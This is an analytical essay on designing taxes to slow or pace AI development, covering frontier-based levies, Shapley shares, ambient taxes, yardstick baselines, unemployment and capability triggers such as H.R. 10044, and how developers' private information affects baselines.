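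How much this excuses a developer depends on how soon a rival would release a comparable model. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month lead equals about 4 points, and a lead of six to twelve months equals 7.5 to 15. A leader with a rival three months behind therefore contributes something, but much less than the whole advance.

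The argument also assumes that rivals would have progressed just as fast without the leader. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces others to race too. If each of the two developers would have reached only 115 instead of 120 without the other, each contributes 5 points, which totals only half of the 20 they added together. Contributions can also add up to more than the total advance. If the advance needed both a developer and a particular chip designer, the frontier would have stayed at 100 had either been missing, so each contributed all 20 points and a levy on contributions would charge for 40.

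Philosophers have disagreed about whether such an excuse is valid. Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to think only the effects of a particular act can make that act right or wrong. According to Petersson's *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, his case rested mainly on intuitions about groups of acts that together do more than enough to cause a harm. But Parfit withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), and concluded that "we never need to appeal" to the effects of what people do together.

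A legislature does not have to settle that dispute, which is about how one person should judge one act, because it sets the rules for every developer in its jurisdiction at once. It can compare a world in which both developers hold back with one in which neither does, and the difference is 20 points. The excuse still holds only when the rival is outside the legislature's jurisdiction. If a foreign rival would have reached 115 regardless, the two developers together added 5 points.

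### Splitting the joint effect

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a joint result among the participants. Each developer's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In the example, whichever developer joins first adds 20 points and the other adds none. Each is first in one of the two orders, so each has a share of 10 points and owes $10.

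If the baseline is 100 and one developer reaches 120 and the other 110, the stronger adds 20 points when it arrives first and 10 when it arrives second, an average of 15. The weaker adds 10 points when it arrives first and nothing when it arrives second, an average of 5. As long as each developer would have reached its level alone, the method splits each point of progress equally among the developers that achieved it. The shares always add up to 20, so the government collects the same revenue regardless of how the developers rank.

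Sempere considers it an advantage that order of arrival doesn't matter, because nobody can then improve their share by acting earlier or later. But under a levy on moving the frontier, a developer that matches the leader months later owes as much as the leader, which gives up part of the original idea.

An equal split seems unfair if the second developer succeeded only by copying the first. Suppose the second would have reached 105 alone. It adds 5 points if it arrives first and none if it arrives second, so its share falls to the average, 2.5, and the first developer's rises to 17.5. To make this correction, the tax office has to estimate how far each possible group of developers would have advanced by itself. Five developers form 31 such groups, and the tax office can observe only the group of all five.

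Without the correction, developers could lower their bills by giving their models away. If a developer published its 120-point model, the most advanced in the world, and 19 other firms released copies, each of the 20 firms would owe $1, and the developer would save $19.

The result also depends on who counts as one participant. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity's share of a vaccination campaign falls from 250,000 people to about 45,000 when he counts the government as ten separate agencies. Likewise, three developers that all reach 120 owe $6.67 each. If two of them merge, the two remaining companies owe $10 each, so the merged company owes $3.33 less than its two parts owed together.

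### Charging only the lead

A simpler levy charges only the leader, and only for its distance from the next firm:

leader's charge = rate × (leader's score − next firm's score)

If the leader scores 120 and the runner-up 110, the leader owes $10 and the runner-up owes nothing. If the runner-up would have reached 110 anyway, the 10-point gap is the leader's own contribution, measured without estimating shares. Charging the leader only for what nobody else achieved is a reasonable standard of fairness toward the leader.

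When the baseline is a rival's model, developers that tie owe nothing, whether both reach 120 points or 200. If the lead is about 4 points at the end of a year in which the frontier advanced by 15, roughly three quarters of the year's progress goes untaxed. Such a levy would do little to slow AI as a whole, because the developers just behind the leader can advance without paying it.

The leader can also save $1 for every point it adds to the runner-up's score. It could license its methods to a rival, or the two could agree to release equal models on the same day. People who fear that one company will gain too much power might welcome a tax that encourages leaders to share, but those who fear the capability itself would not.

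### Charging everyone for the industry's excess

Environmental economists have studied a related problem, in which many farms pollute a stream and nobody can tell whose fertilizer is in the water. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging each suspected polluter according to the pollution in the whole stream:

each farm's payment = t × (measured pollution − target) + k

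The rate t applies to the full excess, and the fixed penalty k applies only when pollution exceeds the target. When pollution falls below the target, the first term becomes a refund. The government can use either part alone. Economists call this an ambient tax.

Suppose two developers share a target of 200 units of compute and each uses 120. Under an ambient tax of $1 a unit, each owes $40 for the 40-unit excess, and the government collects $80. If the developers instead split a single $40 bill, an extra unit would cost the one that used it only 50 cents, and each would be tempted to let the other cut back. The ambient tax charges that developer the full $1. Segerson points out that the government can remove this free-riding because total payments don't have to equal total damage. The government could also estimate the industry's compute from chip sales, without seeing any developer's logs.

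The method works for compute because the total is a sum, so any developer can reduce it. A frontier is a maximum, so if one of the two developers at 120 points stops at 110, the frontier is still 120 and that developer still owes $20. *Nonpoint source pollution taxes and excessive tax burden* emphasizes that an ambient tax works only if firms recognize that their decisions affect the total, and a developer in a tie would correctly conclude that its restraint does not affect the frontier.

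The table compares the charges when the frontier starts at 100 and the rate is $1 a point. Both developers would have reached their levels alone, and the stronger one releases its model first. The last two columns start from a tie at 120.

| Basis of the charge | Both reach 120 | One reaches 120, the other 110 | Saving if the first to release stops at 119 alone | Combined saving if both stop at 119 |
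|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points above last year's frontier | $20 and $20 | $20 and $10 | $1 | $2 |
| Moving the frontier first | $20 and $0 | $20 and $0 | $1 | $1 |
| Shapley share | $10 and $10 | $15 and $5 | $0.50 | $1 |
| Lead over the next firm | $0 and $0 | $10 and $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Industry's total excess | $20 and $20 | $20 and $20 | $0 | $2 |

The ambient tax is the hardest of these to defend as fair. A small developer that has never come near the frontier owes the same $20 as the leader. Segerson would let rates differ between polluters, but warns that this might be illegal discrimination between taxpayers. Refunds would be costly too. If five developers together were 10 units below the target, each would receive credit for the whole reduction, and the government would pay $50. A fixed penalty with no refunds avoids that expense.

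An ambient tax has a stronger effect on developers who cooperate. *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate* (Millock and Salanié, 2005) shows that polluters who coordinate need a much smaller tax, because they take into account how much each one's pollution adds to the others' tax bills. At a rate of $1, an extra unit would cost a group of five cooperating developers $5, so a rate of 20 cents would have the same effect on them as $1 has on developers acting separately. A regulator usually cannot see whether firms are cooperating, so it sets the rate too high for groups that do and too low for groups that don't. Millock and Salanié suggest offering a choice between a low ambient tax and an ordinary tax on each firm's measured pollution, since only groups that cooperate would choose the ambient tax.

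They know of few real ambient taxes. The closest they cite is a Florida law that automatically raises land taxes if the region misses a target for reducing phosphorus in the Everglades.

Cooperation between AI developers could also be illegal. Felstead writes that American courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them, and that a formal pact to pause AI development might fall under that rule. He thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove this problem. An ambient tax would give developers a financial reason to cooperate without requiring them to stop, so their agreement might still be illegal.

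### Targets set by peers

Regulators of monopolies have long used rivals as a reference. If a regulator sets a company's price to cover its costs, the company has little reason to cut those costs. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed making each firm's price depend on the costs of identical firms instead.

Suppose three hospitals spend $9,000, $10,000 and $11,000 on the same operation, and the regulator pays each one the average cost of the other two. The cheapest receives $10,500 and makes $1,500, while the most expensive receives $9,500 and loses $1,500. A hospital that cuts its cost by $100 keeps the full $100, because its own cost doesn't affect what it is paid. Shleifer notes that Medicare, the American health program for older people, pays hospitals in a very similar way. Chong and Huet (2016) list other uses of this method in Japanese railways, Norwegian buses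 and British water supply.

A levy could set each developer's baseline at the average compute use of its rivals and charge for any use above it. If three developers use 200, 250 and 300 units, their baselines are 275, 250 and 225. At $1 a unit, the largest developer owes $75, the middle one owes nothing, and the smallest would receive $75 if the law allowed refunds.

A baseline set by rivals would solve two problems with the baselines in earlier sections. An extra unit costs the developer the full $1 because it does not raise the developer's own baseline next year, so the ratchet effect disappears as long as rivals do not react. And when a new generation of chips lets everyone grow faster, the baselines rise without a new forecast.

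With refunds, the charges and refunds always add up to zero, so the levy raises no revenue. It still discourages growth, since each developer gains $1 by using one unit less. Without refunds, the levy gives developers below their baselines no reason to cut back, and if all three grow to the same size, none pays anything.

The firms also have to be comparable. Shleifer's mechanism extends to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, but AI developers also differ in ways that are hard to observe, such as their research ideas and private chip contracts. Comparing growth rates instead of sizes only partly solves this problem. Suppose the developer in the worked example grows from 100 units to 250 while two rivals double and a small start-up grows tenfold. The rivals' average growth is 4.67-fold, so the developer's baseline is about 467 and it owes nothing. Without the start-up, its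 baseline would be 200 and it would owe $50.

Chong and Huet warn that collusion can undermine yardstick competition. With refunds, one more unit costs the developer that uses it $1 but raises each of its two rivals' baselines by half a unit, which saves them $1 in total. Three developers that agreed to expand together would therefore pay nothing extra as a group. With only a handful of leading developers, they could coordinate with little arranging, perhaps just by watching one another's announcements.

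### What a tax on being first does to a race

Suppose two developers have each finished a model that scores 120, and the first to release it owes $20 million. If a head start in the market is worth $15 million, each would rather go second, and both wait. If it is worth $25 million, both hurry to release, and the levy only moves most of the winner's gain to the government. A levy on being first therefore delays releases only if it is larger than the value of the lead.

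The delay could give safety researchers time to test the models, but a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor in the meantime. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic bars any new model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, except for safety research, and that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. A levy that applied when a developer first used such a model internally would also cover this work, if the tax office could see it.

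A developer that is certain to stay ahead benefits from waiting mainly because it pays the tax later, as it would under a levy on growth above last year's level. A developer with close rivals has more to gain from waiting, because a rival may advance the frontier first and pay the tax instead. The levy therefore discourages a leader most when a rival is about to overtake it, which is also when the leader's restraint does least to slow the frontier.

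If the office uses last year's frontier as everyone's baseline, the runner-up can face a stronger deterrent than the leader. The leader's extra points raise its own baseline for the next year, so its effective rate is only about 9 percent, as it would be if its baseline were its own level last year. A runner-up already above last year's frontier pays the full rate on extra points, because they do not raise next year's baseline.

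Developers outside the tax may still move the frontier. Suppose a taxed developer would have reached 120 and an untaxed foreign one reaches 115. If the tax leads the first developer to stop at 110, its own result falls by 10 points but the frontier falls by only 5, and a company beyond the legislature's control now leads. Faivre and Cen expect taxes on electricity and water to send some computing abroad, and a developer could also release a new model through a foreign subsidiary.

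The legislature would also have to decide whether foreign models count toward the baseline. If they do, a taxed developer that reaches 120 after the foreign release owes $5 instead of $20, so rapid progress abroad reduces the tax at home. If they don't, the developer pays tax on 15 points that the foreign model had already added, contrary to the principle that matching the frontier should be untaxed.

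Many people in the industry want restraint that applies to everyone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves and are urging governments and rivals to act. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause, as Felstead quotes them, include several well-resourced developers in several countries stopping under the same conditions and verifying that the others have stopped. Lester thought that requiring an international body's permission for models beyond some measure of the state of the art would be far more feasible than taxing them, because probably fewer than five firms had a realistic chance of winning the race to human-level AI.

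## Levies that respond to unemployment, wages or capability triggers

A legislature can avoid giving each developer its own baseline by charging for everything the developer sells and letting the rate depend on a condition outside the firm, such as the national unemployment rate:

charge = rate under current conditions × whole quantity

A levy with one of these triggers still needs a reference level, but that level describes the economy or the technology instead of the developer. Congress has to choose the unemployment rate, wage or capability score at which the tax starts or rises. A developer has no base years to inflate and no reason to fear a stricter target next year, and a start-up gets the same terms as Google.

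### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 10044, on August 6. It would tax companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run. Each company would calculate two charges and pay the larger:

charge = max(token rate × value of tokens, transaction rate × AI revenue)

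The revenue figure includes certain dealings with affiliates. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, the token rate is 2 percent and the transaction rate 3 percent when the U-4 unemployment rate is 5.0 percent or less. U-4 counts people who are looking for work plus discouraged workers, who have stopped looking because they believe there are no jobs for them. Above 5.0 percent, the bill's formulas raise both rates. The tax would start one year after enactment, and the Treasury could suspend it in an extraordinary national emergency.

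At the starting rates, a developer with $10 billion in AI revenue and tokens with a market value of $12 billion would face a token-based charge of $240 million and a revenue-based charge of $300 million. It would owe the larger, $300 million. The token-based charge is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue.

Casar told the *New York Times* that the two measures would stop companies from "gaming the system" by redefining a token, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. But a tax on the tokens' value, unlike one on their number, is already hard to avoid that way. The second measure matters more for a company that gives AI away. A software firm that adds a free assistant to its products earns no AI revenue from it, but could still owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens, depending on which tokens count. PolicyRisk refers to tokens processed, whereas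 *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, refers to tokens sold, which would exclude free services and the developer's own research.

Suppose the formulas added one percentage point to each rate for every point of U-4 above 5. This slope is illustrative, and the bill's may be steeper or gentler. At a U-4 of 8 percent, the rates would be 5 and 6 percent, and both charges would come to $600 million, twice the original amount owed. At 9 percent, the token-based charge would be larger, at $720 million against $700 million. Even if the slump shrank the developer's business by a fifth, it would owe $480 million at a U-4 of 8 percent, more than it owed before unemployment rose.

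A tax rate that rises with unemployment does little to discourage a developer from displacing workers. The American labor force is about 170 million people, so one more unemployed person raises the unemployment rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point. With the illustrative slope, that costs the developer about $59 a year. An industry with $200 billion in revenue would pay about $1,200 more in total. Any deterrent comes from the level of the tax, which applies equally to AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

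The rising rate is better understood as a way to fund jobs. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) argues that the goal should be to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, and that Congress should adjust the rate if necessary to meet it. It points to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephones for low-income households through a fee that changes every quarter to raise the required revenue. But one percentage point of unemployment is 1.7 million people, and employing them at $60,000 a job would cost $102 billion a year, or about half of an industry revenue of $200 billion. A tax that high would shrink the industry's sales, so the rate would have to rise again to raise the same money.

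In the sponsors' announcement, the computer scientist Serena Booth said that if predictions of mass job loss are wrong, the tax "will raise little revenue". At the lowest rates it would still raise $6 billion a year from that $200 billion, and more as AI sales grow. A recession unrelated to AI would raise revenue further. Casar also argues for the lowest rates on the grounds that employers pay payroll tax on workers but not on AI, which is true whatever the unemployment rate.

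Some economists object to taxing AI that businesses use to produce other things. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes final services, which consumers buy, from productive capital investments. A tax on a hospital's scheduling software becomes part of the cost of care, whereas a tax on a consumer's chatbot subscription does not add to the cost of producing anything else. H.R. 10044 excludes some research and nonprofit uses, but otherwise its rates depend on unemployment rather than on who buys the AI.

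### Choosing a trigger

According to an Axios report relayed in *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026), Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned two measures. One is a progressive excise tax on AI companies' revenue, and the companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profit. The other would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeds 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters. The unemployment trigger applies to the government response and not to the tax, but a legislature could use the same condition to start a levy.

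A trigger can also compare unemployment with its recent past. The Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* would extend unemployment benefits when the three-month average rate is at least half a point above its recent low. The two kinds of trigger behave much like fixed and rolling baselines. The table compares them in a slow rise in unemployment, as might happen if AI displaced workers gradually, and in a sharp recession. For simplicity, it uses annual figures and compares each year's rate with the previous year's.

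| Year | Slow displacement | Above 5.5%? | Up half a point? | Sharp recession | Above 5.5%? | Up half a point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | No | – | 4.4% | No | – |
| 2 | 4.8% | No | No | 6.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 5.2% | No | No | 6.0% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 5.6% | Yes | No | 5.4% | No | No |
| 5 | 6.0% | Yes | No | 4.9% | No | No |

Both triggers respond to the recession immediately. The fixed trigger takes until year four to respond to slow displacement, and the relative trigger never responds. A levy meant to address AI's effects would therefore start sooner in a downturn that AI did not cause than during slow displacement by AI.

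If a tax starts abruptly at its trigger, a small change in unemployment can greatly change what a developer owes, wherever Congress sets the trigger. A 6 percent tax that began at 5.5 percent unemployment would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue $600 million at 5.6 percent and nothing at 5.4 percent. A rate that rises gradually, as in H.R. 10044, avoids this jump. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act does not need an unemployment trigger. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, it combines an AI usage tax and a tax on digital advertising with a 50 percent excess profits tax, and the revenue could fund retraining for displaced workers.

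### A rate that can turn negative

H.R. 10044 assumes that AI is more likely to hurt workers than to help them. In their July 2026 paper *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell point out that the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about this. Using an extended version of a leading macroeconomic model of automation, they compare a world where AI is on balance a substitute for human labor with one where it is a complement, which makes workers more productive. They find that a tax designed for the first world causes large welfare losses in the second, and that a policy designed for the second does badly in the first.

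A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each dollar of AI use costs workers 20 cents in the first world and brings them an extra 20 cents in the second. The right policy is a 20 percent tax in the first world and a 20 percent subsidy in the second. If AI use changes by $1 billion for each percentage point of tax, the yearly gains and losses compared with having no policy are:

| Policy | AI replaces workers | AI complements workers |
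|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% tax | +$2 billion | −$6 billion |
| Fixed 20% subsidy | −$6 billion | +$2 billion |
| Rate that has adjusted to the actual world | +$2 billion | +$2 billion |

Having no policy leaves the rate 20 points from the ideal, while a fixed tax leaves it 40 points away if AI does not replace workers. Because the damage grows with the square of the error, the loss from a wrong policy is three times the gain from a right one. A legislature would therefore have to be more than 75 percent sure that AI replaces workers before the fixed tax was a better choice than no policy.

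A smaller fixed tax is less risky. At 5 percent, it gains about $0.9 billion in the first world and loses about $1.1 billion in the second, so 57 percent confidence that we are in the first world is enough to justify it. But it still does harm in the second world, which is Choi and Connell's point about fixed policies.

One alternative is to tax automation when real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fall and subsidize it when they rise. Of the policies compared, only this one improves welfare in both scenarios. The proposal would first remove the difference between taxes on capital and labor, then introduce a national sales tax on AI use. An independent labor-market body would tie the tax rate to AI-induced unemployment or to the change in real wages, and the rate could be negative.

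The wage-based levy still needs a counterfactual, even though governments already publish wage data. It switches from subsidy to tax at zero wage growth, which makes zero its baseline. Suppose real wages would have risen 1.5 percent a year without AI but rise only 0.5 percent with it. If the rate changes by four points for every point of wage growth, the rule produces a 2 percent subsidy. With the no-AI growth rate as the baseline, the same rule would produce a 4 percent tax, because AI has lowered wage growth by one point.

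Wages also change for reasons other than AI. In 2022 American real wages fell because prices rose faster than pay, and a levy triggered by falling wages would have taxed AI developers for it. Layoffs can even raise the average wage. If 50 workers earn $20 an hour and 50 earn $40, the average is $30. If AI replaces 20 of the lower-paid workers, the average for the remaining 80 rises to $32.50, and a levy based on this average would reward developers for the layoffs. Following the same people over time would avoid this error if the data still counted those who lost their jobs.

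Another model, in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), uses workers' wages before AI improves as the baseline. It divides workers into those whom AI can replace and those whose work it complements. Total wages rise as AI becomes more productive, so the government can tax the gains and bring the first group back to its starting wage while leaving the second better off. For example, if the first group's pay falls from 100 to 80 and an equally large second group's rises from 100 to 150, a transfer of 20 leaves them at 100 and 130. The right tax rate changes as AI improves, so a fixed rate fails here too. If the first group's pay would have grown without the improvements in AI, the fixed baseline falls further below that pay each year.

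### Telling AI apart from a recession

Casar described his tax to the *New York Times* as one that "ramps up if A.I. starts to cause significant job loss". His bill raises the rate when total unemployment rises, for whatever reason. The quantity he described is:

AI-induced unemployment = actual unemployment − unemployment without AI

The official unemployment rate reached 10 percent in October 2009 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, and AI caused neither peak. The total rate can also fail to show job losses that AI does cause. If a boom would have brought the rate down from 4.5 to 3.5 percent but AI keeps it at 4.5, AI has put 1.7 million people out of work, but the rates in H.R. 10044 stay at their minimum.

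Choi and Connell's plan targets the right quantity if the independent body uses AI-induced unemployment, but someone has to estimate that figure, and researchers disagree about AI's effect on jobs. In August 2026, Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. In October, the Banque de France, the French central bank, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. In November, the news site Head Topics reported that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure.

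These findings may be compatible, but they could support very different tax rates. Comparing exposed jobs with other jobs removes the effect of a general slowdown in youth hiring, such as the one in Canada. It can also exaggerate AI's effect. If exposed and unexposed jobs each start with 100 workers and 10 people move from exposed jobs to unexposed ones, employment in exposed jobs ends up 18 percent lower than in unexposed jobs (90 versus 110), though nobody is unemployed.

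Even the largest plausible estimate of AI's effect on young workers would barely change the national unemployment rate. Suppose 3 million young Americans would hold highly exposed jobs without AI, and AI cuts that number by 19 percent, or 570,000. The unemployment rate would rise by a third of a percentage point if they all became unemployed, and would not rise if they all found other work. A tax linked to AI-induced unemployment could therefore depend on an estimate anywhere between zero and 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the unemployment rate moves in an ordinary slowdown.

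Earlier in 2026, when unemployment was 4.4 percent, the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, said there was only a weak case that AI was the main cause of the slowdown in entry-level office jobs. But in the spring, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas found that companies cited AI for 21,490 of the 88,387 layoffs it recorded, more than any other reason, according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*.

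Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that even where AI is not replacing individual jobs, companies are spending the money for those roles on AI. A company that lays off staff to pay for data centers has cut jobs because of AI, but no AI does their work. A tax office would have to decide whether such layoffs count. Counting layoffs would also miss jobs that employers never fill, which is where the French study found the change.

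Better records would help. A bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. But if these reports determined a tax rate, companies that buy a lot of AI would have a reason to blame layoffs on something else. H.R. 10044 would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year from 2027 to 2031 to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay, shorter hours and more temporary jobs. The trigger in H.R. 10044 would miss all three effects, because U-4 counts anyone with a job as employed.

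### Conditions inside the firm

A government could avoid national estimates by looking at each employer instead. Carter Price's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026) proposes a tax that rises with a company's profit per worker. A company with $1 million in profit and 100 employees makes $10,000 per worker. If it replaces 90 of them with AI and its profit stays the same, it makes $100,000 per worker and moves into a higher tax bracket. Price would pair this tax with a flat tax on business revenue and abolish the employer payroll tax.

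To calculate a tax on profit per worker, the tax office needs only a company's profit and headcount. But the tax falls on the companies that use AI, and AI developers that make no profit would owe nothing. Profit per worker also rises when a company outsources its cleaning or raises its prices. The brackets are based on a fixed level of normal profit per worker, although profit per worker differs widely between a software firm and a restaurant chain even without AI.

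*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the economic argument for taxing automation directly. In its model, automation reduces demand because dismissed workers spend less. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a year by replacing one worker with AI, and the worker's lower spending costs that company and nine others $3,000 each in profit. The first company gains $7,000 and the other nine lose $27,000 in total. Each company has a reason to automate, but all ten end up worse off if they all do. More competition makes the problem worse, because each company bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. The paper concludes that only a corrective tax on automation solves the problem, and that a basic income or a tax on capital income does not.

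Their result holds if AI displaces workers faster than the economy can reabsorb them, which is another condition a government would have to measure. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI instead becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. This could happen before unemployment rises, and the paper suggests it may happen soon. A tax office could watch for a narrowing pay gap between the two kinds of work, but a construction boom would also narrow it.

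### Capability triggers

Unemployment data show harm after it has happened, so a levy that starts when AI reaches a certain capability could act earlier. In the June 2026 essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, Felipe Calero treats catastrophic risk and mass unemployment as separate problems that need separate restrictions.

His hard cap on research compute is meant for catastrophic dangers that can arise suddenly, such as an AI that pursues goals its developer did not intend. The progressive tax below the cap would address harms that grow more smoothly with capability, and a limit on single training runs would make evasion harder. Each tax bracket is a fixed baseline with its own rate. For example, if the cap is 100 units, the first 40 are free, the next 30 cost $1 each and the last 30 cost $5 each, then a developer that uses 90 units owes $130 and pays $5 for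 its last unit.

Calero prefers this to a pause on the grounds that time is most valuable at certain levels of capability. Suppose the dangerous range runs from 170 to 200 on a capability index that rises by 15 points a year, so that AI passes through it in two years. A six-month pause adds at most half a year, and less if developers stockpile chips and ideas and then catch up, which Calero calls an overhang. Restrictions that halve the pace within the range add two years. However, they have to start near 170, so the government needs to know where the range begins and how close the best models are.

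To address mass unemployment, Calero proposes a tax on deployment, the use of finished models, that applies once models reach a set capability. He reasons that the more intensively companies use powerful AI, the faster it displaces workers, so taxing use can control the speed of displacement. Developers would have to separate compute used for deployment from compute used for research, which AI agents make difficult. When a developer's own agents write the code for its next model, they are both a finished product in use and part of its research. If deployment and research were taxed at different rates, the developer would classify the compute under the lower one.

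An abrupt capability threshold has the same drawback as an abrupt unemployment trigger. With a threshold of 160 points and a 10 percent tax on revenue, a developer earning $5 billion owes nothing for a model that scores 159 and $500 million for one that scores 161. Epoch AI's range for Claude Fable 5 includes both scores. A rate of 1 percent for each point above the threshold would reduce the bill at 161 to $50 million.

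The gate depends on the assumption that job losses begin near a known level of capability. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 35 points between April 2024 and June 2026, yet economists still dispute whether AI has reduced employment. A weaker model that many companies use may also displace more people than a stronger one that few can afford. Like any fixed baseline, a fixed gate would soon exempt very little.

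Congress could require both a capability level and a rise in unemployment before a levy starts. The 2009 recession would not have triggered such a levy, because no AI of the time would have reached the required capability. But once models had reached it, that condition would always hold, and any later recession would trigger the levy.

A government could instead adjust a rule continuously as measured capability changes. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the government measure the most advanced models, for example with Epoch's index plus some private tests, and use the results to adjust the minimum amounts of compute that companies must allocate to particular uses. The government could set a tax rate the same way, for example at 5 percent after a year in which the index rose by less than 10 points and 15 percent after a year of faster growth. If the higher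 rate then slowed progress to 9 points a year, the rate would fall back to 5 percent and progress could speed up again. The government could avoid this cycle by lowering the rate only after several slow years, but developers would then pay the higher rate even if progress had slowed for reasons unrelated to the tax.

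## Who sets the baseline and how it is revised

A developer and the tax authority can both observe the unemployment rate, but the developer knows more about its own prospects, including how many chips it has ordered, which training runs it has planned and how its unreleased models score. In the worked example, a developer that expects to reach 250 units saves $50 if it persuades the authority that ordinary growth would take it to 250 units rather than 200.

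Regulators of monopolies face the same information gap. With full information, a regulator could set targets that a company could meet but not beat. Without it, companies can beat their targets and earn more than the regulator allowed for. A paper by the consultancy Frontier Economics discusses this effect, which advisers to British regulators called the informational wedge. The equivalent in a levy is the tax a developer avoids because the authority set its baseline too high.

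### What Anthropic withheld

Before its November assessment, METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret.

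In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that withholding the causes of the speed-up makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worry METR. On December 4, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, gave a House of Commons committee the same reason for refusing to share the unredacted report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that keeping information from the public does not rule out sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11.

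Tax authorities can already demand a company's records and keep them confidential, which is the arrangement Byrne proposes. Anthropic's objection to publication would therefore carry little weight against an audit. But if a baseline rests on secret evidence, rivals and voters cannot check it. Access to the records would also resolve only part of the uncertainty. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were as unsure as METR's about what to make of it.

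A developer can also present the same evidence in different ways without lying. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of the same report that its central estimate was just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. If a levy had started at a factor of 2, an authority with only the public report would have had no reason to charge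 Anthropic.

### A path written into the statute

The simplest response to the gap is for Congress to write the whole baseline path into law without asking developers for anything. The baseline might be 200 units in the first year, for example, and double each year after that. A developer can calculate its baseline for any future year and has little to dispute in court beyond what counts as a unit. The drawback is that the path becomes outdated, as the base years of the research credit did.

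Amending a tax is at least easier than amending most other AI rules. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas other bills often need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. But every amendment gives developers a chance to lobby for a higher path.

Congress could instead fix a formula for calculating the baseline from published data. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, uses formulas like this for some of the costs it regulates, with allowances that follow a price index or the volume of work. A levy's baseline could follow the industry's total compute in use. If a developer with 250 of the industry's 2,500 units adds one more, the total rises by 0.04 percent and the developer's baseline of 200 rises by 0.08 units, so it would still pay 92 percent of the stated rate on the added unit.

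### Reviews at set intervals

Ofgem sets most of its limits through periodic reviews, in which it decides how much each gas or electricity network company may spend over several years and recover from customers. A company that spends less keeps part of the saving until the next review, when Ofgem can lower the allowance to match.

Suppose a developer pays a tax of $1 for each unit of compute it uses above a baseline, and every five years the tax authority resets the baseline to the developer's latest level of use. A developer that permanently cuts its use by 10 units saves $10 a year until the next review. It saves $50 in total if it makes the cut in the first year but only $10 if it does so in the fifth, so it may delay an improvement discovered late until after the review. It also has an incentive to use more compute in the review year, when an extra unit costs $1 in tax but, at a discount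 rate of 10 percent, saves tax worth $3.79 over the next five years. The authority could weaken this incentive by setting the baseline to the average of all five years. After counting the later tax savings, an extra unit would then cost the developer 48 cents in the first year and 24 cents in the last.

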